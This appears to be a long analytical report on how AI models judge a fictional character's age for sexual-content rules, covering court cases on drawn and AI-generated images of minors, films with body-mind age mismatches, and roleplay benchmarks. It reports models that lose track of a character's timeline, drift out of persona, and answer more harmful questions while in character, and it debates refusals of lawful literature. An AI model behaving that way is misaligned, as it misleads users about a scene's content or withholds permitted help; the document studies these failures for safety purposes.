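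Section 1466A of the US federal criminal code covers obscene visual depictions of minors, including drawings and cartoons, even if the minor doesn't exist. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton* (2025), the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit described a case in which police found three anime images on a man's computer and a jury convicted him under this section. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, apparently filed in the same case, Hall and Carpenter (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment allows such a conviction over a cartoon that shows no real child.

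Section 1466A has no equivalent of England's rule for a figure with some adult features. One part requires that the image depict a minor, and another also covers certain images that appear to be of one. A jury would probably judge a drawing of Ines under the spell by what it sees, though the defense could argue that the drawing depicts an adult.

### The Anderegg ruling on private possession

The most recent major decision under section 1466A concerns images made with AI. Prosecutors allege that Steven Anderegg, from Wisconsin, used the image generator Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make realistic sexual images of children, and sent some to a minor. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and with transferring them to someone under 16. They accepted that the charged images didn't show a real child.

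On 25 August 2026, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of the possession charge in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg*. It relied on Supreme Court precedents. *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969) recognises a right to possess obscene material in one's home. The Supreme Court made an exception for child pornography in *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), but that case was about images of real children, and the Court later rejected similar arguments for banning virtual images in *Free Speech Coalition*.

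The appeal left the other three charges in place. The decision concerned only Anderegg's circumstances, so it doesn't strike down the ban on possession altogether. It doesn't protect people who distribute such images or change the law on images of real children.

Judge John Lee wrote that the court had "some concerns about the lines these cases draw" but wasn't free to redraw them. According to *Une IA peut-elle créer des images pédocriminelles sans tomber sous le coup de la loi ?*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, he and Judge Joshua Kolar invited the Supreme Court to reconsider the issue in a suitable case. The article noted that the government could still appeal, but it is unclear whether the government has done so.

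The ruling doesn't help with uncertain ages, because everyone agreed that the images depicted children. The judges had to consider whether the children were real and where Anderegg kept the images.

### The same characters under each law

The table shows only whether a character in a sexual drawing would count as a child under each law's test. The legal entries are interpretations, since none of the statutes mentions spells or body swaps. The last column gives the cautious reading of OpenAI's and Anthropic's bans.

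| Character in the drawing | England and Wales | Canada | United States, section 1466A | Company rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines, born 34 years ago, in a nine-year-old's body | Child | Probably a child | Probably a minor | Refuse |
| A mother of 40 in her daughter's 13-year-old body | Child | Probably a child | Probably a minor | Refuse |
| A daughter of 13 in her mother's 40-year-old body | Probably an adult | Unclear | Unclear | Refuse |
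| Ines at 34, in a story that earlier showed her at 15 | Adult | Adult | Adult | Treat as an adult |

Tests based on appearance work well for de-aging, where the problem is visible in the character's body, but badly for the daughter, whose age is clear only from the plot. Prose conveys both plot and appearance through words, so a rule for language models has less reason to put appearance first.

### Why developers use one stricter rule

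OpenAI and Anthropic ban sexual content about minors whether or not it would be legal where the user lives. Much of the reason is probably practical, since a model often lacks information about which country a user is in, and the laws differ widely. France, for example, bans pornographic images of minors even if AI made them and no real person appears, as Clubic notes. A developer that followed local law would need a different test for each country, and a novelist who travelled abroad could get a different answer about the same chapter.

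Many legal tests also apply to a finished work. An American jury can read a whole novel and decide whether it has serious literary value. A model asked for chapter five has no finished novel, and may have only a summary of the first four chapters. If its rule had an exception for literary value, the model would have to rely on the user's claim that the novel has such value.

Some legal protections for private material don't fit an online service. *Stanley* protects what people keep at home, and the exception in *Sharpe* covers work that someone creates alone and keeps private. A company whose model writes a passage and sends it to a customer comes closer to producing and distributing material, which the Anderegg ruling left open to prosecution.

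A model can also refuse on weaker evidence than a criminal court needs, because a wrong refusal does far less harm than a wrong conviction. The Canadian Supreme Court accepted a "reasoned apprehension of harm" as grounds for the possession ban, without scientific proof, and it would be unreasonable to hold a developer to a higher standard for declining to write something.

The objection to a single strict rule is that it excludes lawful literature. This could include serious books like those listed in the Godbout case, since Blanchard had no doubt that the extracts he read were sexual descriptions of minors. A novelist could lawfully publish something comparable in many places today, but a model might not help with the most difficult chapter. Godbout told paNOW, in *Author says acquittal on child pornography charges allows him to 'breathe again'* (2020), that fiction writers across Canada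 could breathe again after the ruling, but an AI company's rule includes no artistic defence and no review by a judge who reads the whole book.

For explicit scenes, the objection doesn't seem strong enough to change the rule. Novelists can still write those scenes themselves, and a model that would write them for a serious artist would also write them for anyone who claimed to be one. The objection is stronger for survivors. OpenAI's exception for personal accounts of abuse covers only non-graphic references in a factual tone, whereas Blanchard thought survivors should be free to tell their stories crudely and directly. A survivor who wants to write that way may get the model's help with every chapter except the one about the abuse.

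## When body and mind have different ages: Big, Poor Things and Interview with the Vampire

An English court would probably treat a drawing of a 13-year-old girl in her mother's body as a picture of an adult, but a JanitorAI moderator would treat the girl as a minor. Popular films and novels have used such mismatches for decades. Audiences have argued about them, and some of the makers have responded, so these works are a useful check on any rule for characters whose body and mind differ in age.

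### A boy in a man's body

In Penny Marshall's comedy *Big* (1988), a boy named Josh Baskin makes a wish at a fairground machine and wakes up as a man of about 30. Common Sense Media's *Parents' Guide to Big* gives his age before the wish as 13, while Nathan's *Big Review* gives it as 12. Josh's mind doesn't change. He finds work at a toy company, where Susan, an executive, takes him for an adult and falls for him.

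The wish is the reverse of de-aging. It also differs from a time skip, because Josh hasn't lived the missing years.

The film implies that Josh and Susan sleep together, as The Vintage News (2023) points out, yet it was rated PG in the United States. Nathan called Susan "far too old for him, at least on the inside". An essay on the Filmspotting podcast's website says the relationship "should feel much skeevier than it does". Video File Blog (2025) still finds the film delightful, except that it "glosses right over" what the romance implies.

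Defenders see *Big* as a childhood fantasy in which a boy who dreams of being grown up naturally dreams of having a girlfriend too. David Moscow, who played the young Josh, said in 2018 that nobody could make the film that way today.

Audiences may have accepted the romance partly because they were watching two adult actors, but the adult body doesn't fully explain it. The actress Debra Winger suggested making the child a girl. *How Big Beat the Odds* quotes Marshall telling the New York Post that she hadn't done so because the story was "a little more acceptable" with a boy and a woman, and "impossible" the other way round. A 13-year-old girl in a 30-year-old woman's body would have the same two ages as Josh, so the child's sex wouldn't matter if the adult body made the romance harmless.

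A model could help write most of *Big*, including the job, the giant piano and Josh's friendship with Susan. It would have to leave out the night they spend together, regardless of the child's sex.

### A mind that grows up in an adult body

In Yorgos Lanthimos's *Poor Things* (2023), a surgeon replaces the brain of a pregnant woman who has killed herself with the brain of her unborn child. At first the resulting person, Bella Baxter, throws food and wets the floor. By the end she is training to be a doctor. Her body is adult throughout, and her sexual relationships begin while her mental age is still rising.

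Some viewers of *Poor Things* objected that a person with a child's brain can't consent. Damn Fine Cup's *Girl, you'll be a woman soon* (2024) accepts that this follows from a literal reading, but doubts that such an absurdist film calls for one. Other critics were more concerned with what the audience is meant to enjoy. Imogen Tilden, in a review quoted in Current Affairs' *What 'Poor Things' Tells Us About Neurodivergence*, called Bella's "mature body and child mind" the template of male fantasy. Clarisse Loughrey gave the film four stars but found parts of it "uncomfortably voyeuristic".

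Emma Stone, who played Bella and helped produce the film, answered that she "didn't see her as a child in any of those scenes", according to The Independent's *Emma Stone responds to claims that Poor Things is 'sexist' and 'exploitative'*. Lanthimos thought even that was too literal, and said that people who discuss the film in terms of a child's brain miss the point of storytelling. He had said earlier, in Air Mail's *A Feminist Frankenstein* (2023), that Bella "starts with a toddler's mind" but develops very fast and has "all the agency" in her discoveries.

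Stone's answer relies on scene age, since the consent objection fails if Bella's mind is adult by the time of the sexual scenes. But the film makes this hard to check. Stone told the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences that she and Lanthimos mapped out Bella's stages of development in rehearsal, and the screenwriter, Tony McNamara, told Screen Daily that Bella's dialogue had to follow her growth. Yet Truthdig's *Nobody's Pretty Little Monster* notes that the film never explains how the brain catches up with the body. One defender, Smith (2024), suggests in *PSA* that Bella might have a mental age of around 18 when she discovers sex. MUBI's *Frankenpixie Dream Girl* compares her mental development at the end of the film to a precocious teenage girl's. A model asked to write one of those scenes wouldn't have firm grounds for treating her mind as an adult's.

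Smith doesn't think the number matters, because none of it is real and Stone is a 35-year-old woman pretending to have a baby's brain. She also argues that showing something isn't the same as approving of it, and compares the complaints with the early attacks on *Lolita*. These are good replies to someone who wants to ban the film, but they don't work as a rule for a language model. The developers' bans cover fictional children too, and someone reading prose isn't watching an adult actress.

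The British Board of Film Classification gave *Poor Things* an 18 rating. According to its notice, also titled *Poor Things*, the distributor first had to re-edit a short sequence in which children were present during sexual activity, with the board citing the Protection of Children Act 1978. The notice doesn't mention Bella's mental age, so the rating shows only that adults in Britain may watch the film, not whether her mind is a child's.

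### A grown mind in a child's body

Claudia, in Anne Rice's 1976 novel *Interview with the Vampire*, has the opposite problem. Louis and Lestat turn her into a vampire when she is five, and her body stops growing while her mind continues to age. Rice created her after losing her five-year-old daughter to leukaemia, according to Television Academy's *Bailey Bass Kills It*.

Claudia is older in the 1994 film (11) than in the novel, and older still in the AMC television series (14). Winter Is Coming's *Why Claudia was aged up for Interview With The Vampire show* (2022) attributes the first change mainly to child labour laws. Rolin Jones, who runs the series, gave partly legal reasons for the second and cast Bailey Bass, who was 19. Claudia is still a minor in all three versions, and casting an adult actress doesn't change the character's age.

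The story treats Claudia's condition as a tragedy. She can come to want a grown woman's life, but she will never have a grown woman's body. Bass called this "a prison". Louis's narration in the novel sometimes describes their bond in romantic terms, and a model should leave the romance out. It could still write her anger at the vampires who made her, or her resentment when strangers treat her as a little girl.

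In AMC's *Interview with the Vampire Q&A*, Bass says that experience matures Claudia's mind but that "the biology of her brain will never mature". So Bass doesn't describe Claudia as simply an adult inside, either.

### Why a child's body or a child's mind is enough

For sexual content, a character in any of these three works counts as a minor if either their bodily age or their mental age in the scene is under 18.

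The argument for going by the body's age is that a sexual scene is partly about bodies, so if the body is a five-year-old's, the scene presents a five-year-old sexually. Claudia's decades of experience explain how she talks and what she wants, but the body described to the reader is still a child's.

The argument about the mind is less obvious, because an adult body can make a scene look like any other scene between adults. But in these stories the childlike understanding is often part of the attraction. ReelViews' *Big (United States, 1988)* describes Susan as "attracted to his innocence". The video essayist Jonathan McIntosh calls a pattern of film heroines "born sexy yesterday". Title's *Is Poor Things with Emma Stone Turning the 'Born Sexy Yesterday'-Trope* reports his argument that the pattern rests on a wish for power over an innocent girl, which science fiction makes acceptable by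 putting her mind into an adult woman's body. If he is right, the adult body excuses the interest in a child's mind. A child's mind also gives the other character an advantage in knowledge and judgement, much like the one an adult has over a real child.

McIntosh's account doesn't fit every such story. *Poor Things* follows Bella's point of view, and the men who want to control her fail. The test still applies to her early scenes because it depends on her mental age, not on whether the author sympathises with her.

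| Character | Point in the story | Bodily age | Mental age | Decision on sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Josh | After the wish | About 30 | 13 | Refuse |
| Josh, if he had never changed back | Ten years later | About 40 | 23 | Treat as an adult |
| Bella | Soon after the operation | Adult | A toddler's | Refuse |
| Bella | On her travels | Adult | Unclear | Refuse |
| Bella | Training as a doctor | Adult | Adult, if the text shows it | Treat as an adult on that condition |
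| Claudia in the novel | Decades after becoming a vampire | 5 | Adult | Refuse |

In the second row, Josh has lived ten more years, so his mind has grown up in the ordinary way. Bella's last row needs more care, because her mind grows at whatever speed the author chooses. Stating that her mind has caught up only gives her another stated age, so the text would have to show her living and reasoning as an adult.

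A drawback of the test is that a model following it would have declined to write some scenes in *Poor Things*, which won the top prize at the Venice Film Festival and an Oscar for Stone. The model could still discuss, review or teach the film.

### The reply that the character is "really" an adult

A line of backstory about a character's age isn't enough to make a forbidden scene permissible, even if it may be true within the plot. People often argue that a vampire who looks ten is really 300, or that Ines under the spell is really 34 inside, but the rest of the scene would be the same without that line, and the reader would still be looking at a child.

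The reply also depends on choosing whichever age makes the character an adult. For Claudia, that means counting her mind and ignoring her body. Defending the romance in *Big* the same way would mean doing the reverse for Josh. Anyone who accepts both arguments has to treat a character as an adult whenever either the body or the mind is adult, which would include both a mother and her 13-year-old daughter after they swap bodies.

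A more thoughtful version of the argument is that someone could love Claudia for her adult mind, and that denying this treats her as less than she is. A story can respect her mind by letting her argue, grieve, plot revenge or run a household. None of that requires a sexual scene, which would also involve her body, and her body is a child's.

### Adults who are small, youthful, disabled, amnesiac or ageless

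Critics of the test worry that it would classify many adults as children. A 30-year-old woman may be four feet ten and still have to show identification in bars, but she has an adult's body, and the test sets no minimum height. The test is whether the text presents her as a child, and one youthful feature in the description of a grown woman doesn't do that.

An elf who stopped aging at 25 is an adult too, whether she is 40 or 4,000. The number of years since birth doesn't determine whether a character counts as a child or an adult.

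The objection about disability needs the fullest answer because people do compare disabled adults to children. In *Is a Learning Disabled Person "Just Like an X Year Old"?*, Joanna Grace (2025) describes a friend of 23 whom people place "at the level of a five year old". He reads and writes roughly like a child in the first years of school, but he is also a sexually aware young man with 23 years of experience. Grace says such comparisons usually refer to one skill, often communication, and suggests asking "In what regard?" Her son beat her at chess when he was six, but nobody would conclude from this that she had the mind of a six-year-old.

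*The Structural Desexualization of Disability*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, notes that people with intellectual disabilities want love and intimacy as others do, but that other people often control their choices. A model that refused every romance involving a character with an intellectual disability would repeat that treatment in fiction.

"Mental age" therefore needs a narrower meaning here than a score on a skill. Josh has a child's mind because he is a child who woke up in a man's body, whereas Grace's friend has an adult's mind that finds some things difficult. JanitorAI blurs this difference in its clause on mental capacity by treating a character without full adult cognition as a minor.

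Whether a disabled adult can consent in a particular scene is a separate and important question. The Conversation's *Oscar contender Poor Things is a film about disability* cites an Australian royal commission's finding that women with disability are nearly twice as likely as other women to have experienced assault. A model can decline to write a scene that exploits a disabled woman without classing her as a child.

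The same distinction applies to memory loss. A man of 40 who forgets his name after an accident still reasons as an adult. If a spell gives him a ten-year-old's understanding, that is age regression, and he counts as a minor until it ends.

### Where the test is hard to apply

Bella's behaviour can easily be read as a child's or as an autistic adult's. An essay in Current Affairs interprets her as an autistic woman. She speaks formally, takes remarks literally and spits out food she dislikes, and she knows what "empirically" means before she has heard of chess. The essay argues that this mixture doesn't match any stage of child development. An ordinary novel could give the same traits to an autistic woman of 30, who would plainly be an adult.

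The operation makes the difference, because the film explicitly gives Bella an infant's brain. The test deliberately lets either the description or the plot establish that a character is a child, and neither can cancel what the other has established. One plot event can therefore make an adult-looking woman count as a child, even though a vampire's 300 years don't make a child's body adult.

In some stories, the plot itself is in dispute. Most of Alasdair Gray's 1992 novel, the source of the film, is a memoir by Bella's husband. She later corrects it and calls herself "a plain, sensible woman", according to MUBI. If she is right, she may never have had a child's brain. A cautious model would follow whichever account the scene is set in, treating the early Bella as having an infant's mind in the husband's memoir and as an adult in her own account.

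Naive characters are harder to judge. McIntosh's examples include Leeloo in *The Fifth Element* and Quorra in *Tron: Legacy*, who are skilled fighters but childlike about the world. Neither has a literal child's brain, and an adult can be unfamiliar with local customs, as travellers often are. But when a scene dwells on how little she understands and makes that her sexual appeal, it comes close to presenting a child, and careful readers could disagree about the point at which it does.

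The test is also much easier to apply to a nine-year-old's mind than to a 17-year-old's. Prose can show that a character has a small child's mind, but little in a character's speech separates 17 from 19. When the mind's age is close to 18, the model has to rely on the story's account of the years the character has lived, or ask the writer.

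## The TimeChara experiment: can a model keep a character at one point in time?

A rule based on scene age works only if the model can keep track of which moment of a character's life it is writing. A model asked for a scene from Harry Potter's fifth year at Hogwarts has to write him as a 15-year-old, even though it has also learned about the married 37-year-old in the epilogue. *TIMECHARA* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured how well models keep a character at one point in time.

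TimeChara is a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models. Its 10,895 items cover 14 characters from the novel series *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. Each item places a character at one moment in the plot, such as Hermione Granger at Christmas in her first year, and the model has to answer an interviewer's question as that character.

TimeChara is about keeping roleplay characters from spoiling the plot by knowing their own future, not about child safety. But a model that gives a schoolboy an adult's memories may have lost track of when the scene takes place, which determines his age.

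### What the interviewer asks

| Question type | Example | Correct answer | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | First-year Harry is asked who his wife is | He has no idea what the interviewer means | 2,923 |
| Past absence | First-year Hermione is asked whether she saw Harry receive the Invisibility Cloak | She wasn't there | 1,886 |
| Past presence | First-year Ron is asked the same question | He was there | 3,459 |
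| Past only | Second-year Harry is asked who Dobby is | He explains who Dobby is | 1,379 |
| False premise | First-year Harry is asked how he became a Slytherin | He is in Gryffindor | 1,248 |

The absence questions are difficult because a model that has learned the whole plot can draw on events Hermione neither saw nor heard about. False-premise questions always concern the past, since a character who doesn't know the future can't correct a mistake about it.

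To build the set, the researchers used GPT-4 models to summarise events from the novels and list who took part. They chose a character and a moment for each event. If the moment came before the event, the item became a future question. If it came afterwards, the list of participants showed whether the character had been present. Finally, they filtered the items by hand.

### How a second model marked the answers

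GPT-4 Turbo graded each answer against a label describing what the character could know at that moment. For example, when the interviewer asks Harry at the end of his first year about flying to school in an enchanted car, the label is that he shouldn't know about the journey, which happens the following September. GPT-4 Turbo wrote out its reasoning, then gave 0 if the answer contradicted the label and 1 if it didn't.

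Ahn and colleagues checked this method on 300 answers they had marked themselves. As judges, both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agreed with the human marks more often when given the labels than when relying on their own memory of the novels.

The check is limited because all 300 answers came from GPT-4 Turbo, which also scored them and helped write the questions. A separate scoring tool that didn't use GPT-4 also rated the researchers' own method above the alternatives, so the main result is less likely to come only from bias in GPT-4 Turbo's scoring.

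### Results for four models from 2024

Marking all the items would have been expensive, so the main experiment used 600. Each model's instructions specified the character's exact point in the story and ruled out mentioning anything later. The table shows the percentage of answers consistent with what the character could know at that point.

| Model | Future | Past absence | Past presence | Past only, including false premises | All 600 |
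|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 44.5 | 53 | 63 | 38 | 46.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29 | 33 | 91 | 41.5 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 46.5 | 75 | 90 | 59 | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 74 | 90 | 65.5 | 64.5 |

GPT-4o was right about events the character had attended 90% of the time, so it knew the novels well. It still failed 54% of the questions about the character's future, even though it had been told not to mention the future. In the paper's illustration, a fifth-year Harry, who is 15, talks about his marriage to Ginny Weasley, which happens when he is an adult.

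More elaborate prompts hardly helped. GPT-4 Turbo scored 48.5% on future questions when it reasoned step by step, 47% after seeing four worked examples, and 48% when it revised its own answers.

Giving the model relevant passages from the books lowered the score to 33.5%, because some of those passages came from later in the story. With only earlier passages, the score rose to 50%. A story app could make the same mistake with Ines. If it searches the manuscript for her name while the model writes the flashback to when she was 15, the search may return her love affair at 34 as background.

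All four models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Nobody seems to have published TimeChara results for the newest models, but the story-writing test by Li and colleagues suggests that models have improved a lot. A later version of GPT-4o made 0.44 timeline errors per 10,000 words, while GPT-5 in its reasoning mode made 0.024. The comparison is rough because GPT-4o wrote much shorter stories, and writing a story is a different task from answering in character.

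### Narrative-Experts: asking when before answering

The researchers' own method, Narrative-Experts, divides the task into three steps, and the same model carries out all of them.

1. A "temporal expert" works out which book and chapter the question refers to, and whether that comes after the character's moment. If it does, the expert writes a hint telling the model not to answer or mention later facts.
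2. If the event is in the past, a "spatial expert" decides whether the character was there. If not, it writes a hint saying so.
3. The model receives any hint along with the question and answers in character.

With this method, GPT-4o's score on questions about the character's future rose from 46% to 94.5%, and its overall score rose from 64.5% to 82.2%. Adding book passages from before the character's point in the story raised the overall score to 87.5%.

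GPT-4o evidently knew when most events happened, but often failed to use that knowledge while playing a character. Asking about the date as a separate question fixed most of the problem. This is good evidence for working out a character's age before writing a scene, instead of relying on the model to consider it while writing.

The gain depends on the model's ability to answer the separate question. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved only from 29% to 47.5% on future questions. The experts also made mistakes, and GPT-4o's score on events the character had attended fell from 90% to 83%. For an age check, the equivalent mistake would be to place a scene from the character's adulthood in childhood and refuse it. The extra steps also make each answer slower and more expensive.

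TimeChara was easier than Ines's story in one respect, because its instructions always stated the character's point in time, which a model often has to infer in a novel. TimeChara's novels were also famous, so the models could draw on their training, whereas an unpublished story is available to them only in the context window.

### Testing how a character behaves at each stage

A character who keeps quiet about the future can still behave like someone older. In *ArcANE*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) therefore tested behaviour as well as knowledge. They divided characters' development into phases and asked the same question at each phase. In one example, a former bully asks Harry Potter for help ten years later. Harry should refuse in the early phase, hesitate in the middle phase and agree in the late phase.

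The main test used 1,754 such scenarios and 25 characters from five books, including *Anna Karenina* and *Don Quixote*. A judge model compared each response with a reference answer and scored the match out of 100. Human reviewers found the judge's verdict plausible in 87% of 70 sampled scenarios.

| Model | Name and chapter only | TimeChara's prompt format | Account of the character's development so far |
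|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 37.2 | 37.4 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.7 | 44.4 | 50.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.9 | 53.1 | 59.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.4 | 52.1 | 62.4 |

The scores aren't percentages of correct answers, so they can't be compared with TimeChara's. But they show that TimeChara's prompt format made little difference to behaviour. Every model did better when given an account of how the character had changed so far.

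The account could be short. Song and colleagues cut it to about one fortieth of its length, leaving little more than the name of each trait and the character's current phase. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-32B still scored within 2.6 points of their results with the full version. A short note giving the character's age in the scene might work just as well, though nobody has tested that.

When the researchers gave their own 32-billion-parameter model an account of how a different character from the same novel develops, it did worse than with no account at all. An outdated age note could mislead a model in a similar way.

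ArcANE also labels each phase with a life stage, from child and adolescent to older adult. The researchers used these labels to prepare the scenarios, but they didn't test whether a model could identify the stage. The labels are also too broad for a child-safety rule, which depends on whether an adolescent is 17 or 18.

Both benchmarks follow the order of the chapters. TimeChara uses book and chapter to place an event before or after the character's moment, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that strongly non-linear novels would first need to be rearranged into the order in which events happen. So neither benchmark shows how a model handles a flashback, where a later chapter returns to a time when the character was younger.

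### Putting flashbacks in the right order

*Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Sadab and colleagues, 2026) tested story time directly, using 360 short English narratives written for the study, most of them without dates. Five models received each narrative with a list of its events and had to state how every event related in time to every other. One narrative mentions late on that an application "had actually been shortlisted in July", which the reader has to place before an interview described much earlier in the passage.

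The models had to say which of two events happened first. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the strongest model, was right about 91% to 92% of the time when the story, the list or both gave the events in their true order. When both put the later event first, its accuracy fell to 74%, and GPT-6-Luna scored 71%. When these models were wrong, they usually followed the order in which the story told the events.

For Ines, that mistake would mean placing the summer she was 15 after the scene in her shop. The model might then continue to treat her as 34 because it misses the flashback.

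These figures cover only the answers the researchers could read, and the models left out or garbled many others because they had to fill in very large tables. The drop for GPT-6-Luna wasn't statistically significant in one analysis. A novelist doesn't give the model a list of events in the wrong order, so neither 74% nor 92% is a good estimate of how often a model would misread a flashback in a real story. The researchers haven't yet measured how often people agree on the answers.

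The models' errors came more often from misreading the text than from combining correct information wrongly, which was rare. Sakhawat and colleagues therefore suggest having a model build a timeline before it answers, which resembles the separate first step in Narrative-Experts.

Video models have done worse. *NEST* (2026), a benchmark for understanding long videos, reports that five of the seven models tested scored zero on a separate set of flashbacks, and the best scored 28.57 out of 100. Film flashbacks often rely on visual cues, so this doesn't show how the same developers' text models would do.

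A program can also keep track of flashbacks outside the model. *KnowMe-Bench* (2026) describes one that uses a stack, a list where items are added and removed only at the top. When a flashback starts, the program adds the new time to the stack. When the flashback ends, the program removes that time and returns to the one below.

The stack is useful for Ines because her flashback takes place while she is under the spell. The program would store nine, her body's age, at the bottom of the stack and add 15 on top for the flashback. When the flashback ends, it would return to nine, not 34. She becomes 34 only when the clock strikes, which changes the bottom entry. A model that returned her to her normal age after the flashback would make her an adult a few lines too early.

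### Keeping a record of a character

Some story systems update a written record of each character after every scene. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) includes the instructions for one of them. The model first decides which parts of a character's profile are stable and which can change. The instructions list physical description and backstory as examples of stable traits, and relationships, goals and mental state as examples of traits that can change. The model then updates the profile only after a "meaningful, lasting change".

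These instructions are sensible for most novels, but they could fail in a de-aging story. The spell changes the traits that the instructions suggest treating as stable, and it lasts only until the clock strikes. A model that followed the examples closely might leave Ines's profile at 34 throughout. The instructions let the model choose which traits are stable for each character, so it could avoid this error. A developer could make the error less likely by requiring an age and a physical description for every scene, even if neither has changed.

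*Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) presents a similar system that writes a book chapter by chapter and updates its record after each one. The paper also points out that when a judge model reads a whole story of 50,000 or 100,000 words, the number of contradictions it reports grows much more slowly than the story does, because it can't list them all. A low error count for a long novel may therefore only mean that the judge missed most of the errors.

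Human readers miss these errors too. Li and colleagues paid two professional web novelists to look for the errors planted in their test set. On a measure that combines missed errors with false alarms, where 1 is perfect, the novelists scored 0.281 and the automatic checker 0.678. A developer can't assume that someone reading a long chat will notice that a character's age has changed.

The same researchers measured how uncertain two Qwen models were about their choice of words. In passages containing contradictions, average uncertainty was 12% higher than in the whole text for one model and 19% higher for the other. A system could recheck the character's age when uncertainty rises, although a model can also make mistakes when its uncertainty is low.

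### Drift in long roleplay

In a long roleplay, a model can fail to stay in character even when the whole conversation still fits in its context window. In *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), seven models played eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat, for more than 100 rounds of conversation. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. All the conversations fitted easily within the models' context windows.

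The models gradually stopped sounding like the characters and returned to their usual manner. This happened faster when users asked for practical help, such as recipes or travel plans, than when they asked about the character. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work that found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation.

If a model drifts while playing Ines at 15, she may start to sound like an adult even though she is still 15 in the story.

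The safety results were more encouraging. At first, models playing a character were more likely to answer harmful questions than the same models without one. As the conversation went on, they refused more of these questions, until they were about as cautious as usual. But in conversations about the character, they also refused more harmless questions. The harmful questions were direct requests for dangerous help, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the harm depends on a fictional character's age.

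### A boundary that should be sharp

The applicable rule changes on a character's 18th birthday. Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, studied how models handle another sharp boundary, a person's death. The researchers had four models play 100 historical figures who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked them about US presidents from before and after each figure's death. They expected the models to answer questions about the figure's lifetime and decline later ones.

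The four models rarely declined to answer questions about the years after their character's death. Llama 3.1 8B declined 18.7% of them and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 9.6%, while Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4.1-nano almost always answered. Llama sometimes declined and then answered anyway. In its role-play, Marie Curie, who died in 1934, said she didn't know who the 46th president was, then "asked" her husband and named Joe Biden.

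The models that did decline did so gradually more often as the questions moved past the year of death. A model that tracked the date precisely would have changed its behaviour at that year. If models treat an 18th birthday as loosely, they will be least reliable with characters aged 17 and 18, where the decision is most sensitive.

The comparison has limits. The prompt never told the models to stay within the person's lifetime, and Bai and colleagues accept that a user might prefer a historical figure who can discuss current events. The models tested are also small or old. And developers explicitly train their models to notice the number 18, unlike the year Marie Curie died.

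Llama always answered correctly when the researchers asked whether a historical figure was dead or alive, but its accuracy fell to 88.9% when it was playing that figure and they asked, "Are you dead or alive?" An app that needs to know how old Ines is should therefore ask a model that isn't playing her.

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) finds that small changes in prompt formatting can also affect whether a model keeps a character from using information in the context that the character shouldn't have. Flashbacks raise this problem because the earlier chapters about the adult Ines are still in the context while the model writes her at 15.

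### Why knowing what a character knows isn't enough

TimeChara's questions could help establish a character's mental age, because a 15-year-old can't remember being 30. They work less well when body and mind have different ages, for example if an interviewer asks Ines to name the apprentice she hired when she was an adult.

| Scene | Bodily age | Mental age | Can Ines name her apprentice? | Decision on sexual content |
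|---|---|---|---|---|
| In her shop | 34 | 34 | Yes | Treat as an adult |
| Under the clock's spell | 9 | 34 | Yes | Refuse |
| In the flashback | 15 | 15 | No | Refuse |
| Under a stronger spell that also changes her mind | 9 | 9 | No | Refuse |
| In her shop, after an accident that destroyed her memory | 34 | 34 | No | Treat as an adult |

A model could answer all five questions correctly and still fail to account for the clock's spell having given her a child's body. It could also mistake the woman with memory loss for a child, because she knows as little about her adult life as the girl of 15 does. A test for age has to cover the character's body and reasoning as well as her memory.

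A model that gets both ages right might still make the wrong decision. *CHARM* (2026), a benchmark of roleplay characters from different cultures, separates two reasons why a character might reveal something it shouldn't know. The model may fail to recognise the limit of the character's knowledge, or it may recognise the limit and ignore it. A model writing the flashback could likewise fail to notice that Ines is 15, or know her age and write a sexual scene anyway, and better timelines would fix only the first problem.

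A poor TimeChara score doesn't prove that a model is unsafe. A model playing fifth-year Harry might tell an interviewer that he has a wife, yet refuse to write sexual content about him because it has learned that stories set at Hogwarts are usually about children.

### The missing test

A limited search of recent papers found no test that changes a character's age partway through a story and then checks the model's decision about sexual content. Developers may run such tests privately, since Anthropic includes long conversations in its child-safety testing.

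Several published methods come close. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), a study of how models portray ageing, has a model estimate the main character's age, quote up to three clues from the text, and record its confidence and whether the story states the age. This would be a good way to find out what age a model assigns to Ines, but it produces one age for the whole story, and we need a separate one for each scene.

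*Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of intimate roleplay with chatbots, uses a model to label characters as minors or adults. The model relies only on what a character's profile explicitly states, so it would label Ines an adult without accounting for the spell. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), which tests whether models stick to their assigned roles, includes a case where a player says they are under 18 and the model has to tone down the scene. That case concerns the user's age, which developers' rules treat separately from a character's.

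The missing test would have to record the model's answer about age separately from its decision. For a request for sexual content during Ines's flashback, there are four possible results:

| Age the model gives | Decision | What the result means |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Refuse | The model got both right |
| 15 | Write | The model knew her age and broke the rule |
| 34 | Write | The model missed the flashback |
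| 34 | Refuse | The decision is right, but the model misread her age |

A test that counted only refusals would score the first and last results equally. The last could come from a model that refuses all sexual content, or one that reacts to a word such as "school". Asking again once Ines is 34 would help identify such a model.

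## Deciding scene by scene which age applies

No developer or platform seems to have published a procedure for working out a character's age in each scene of a story. JanitorAI's policy on minors comes closest, but it applies to a character's whole profile. The four steps below combine the platforms' and developers' rules, the court cases and the experiments, and no company is known to use them in this form.

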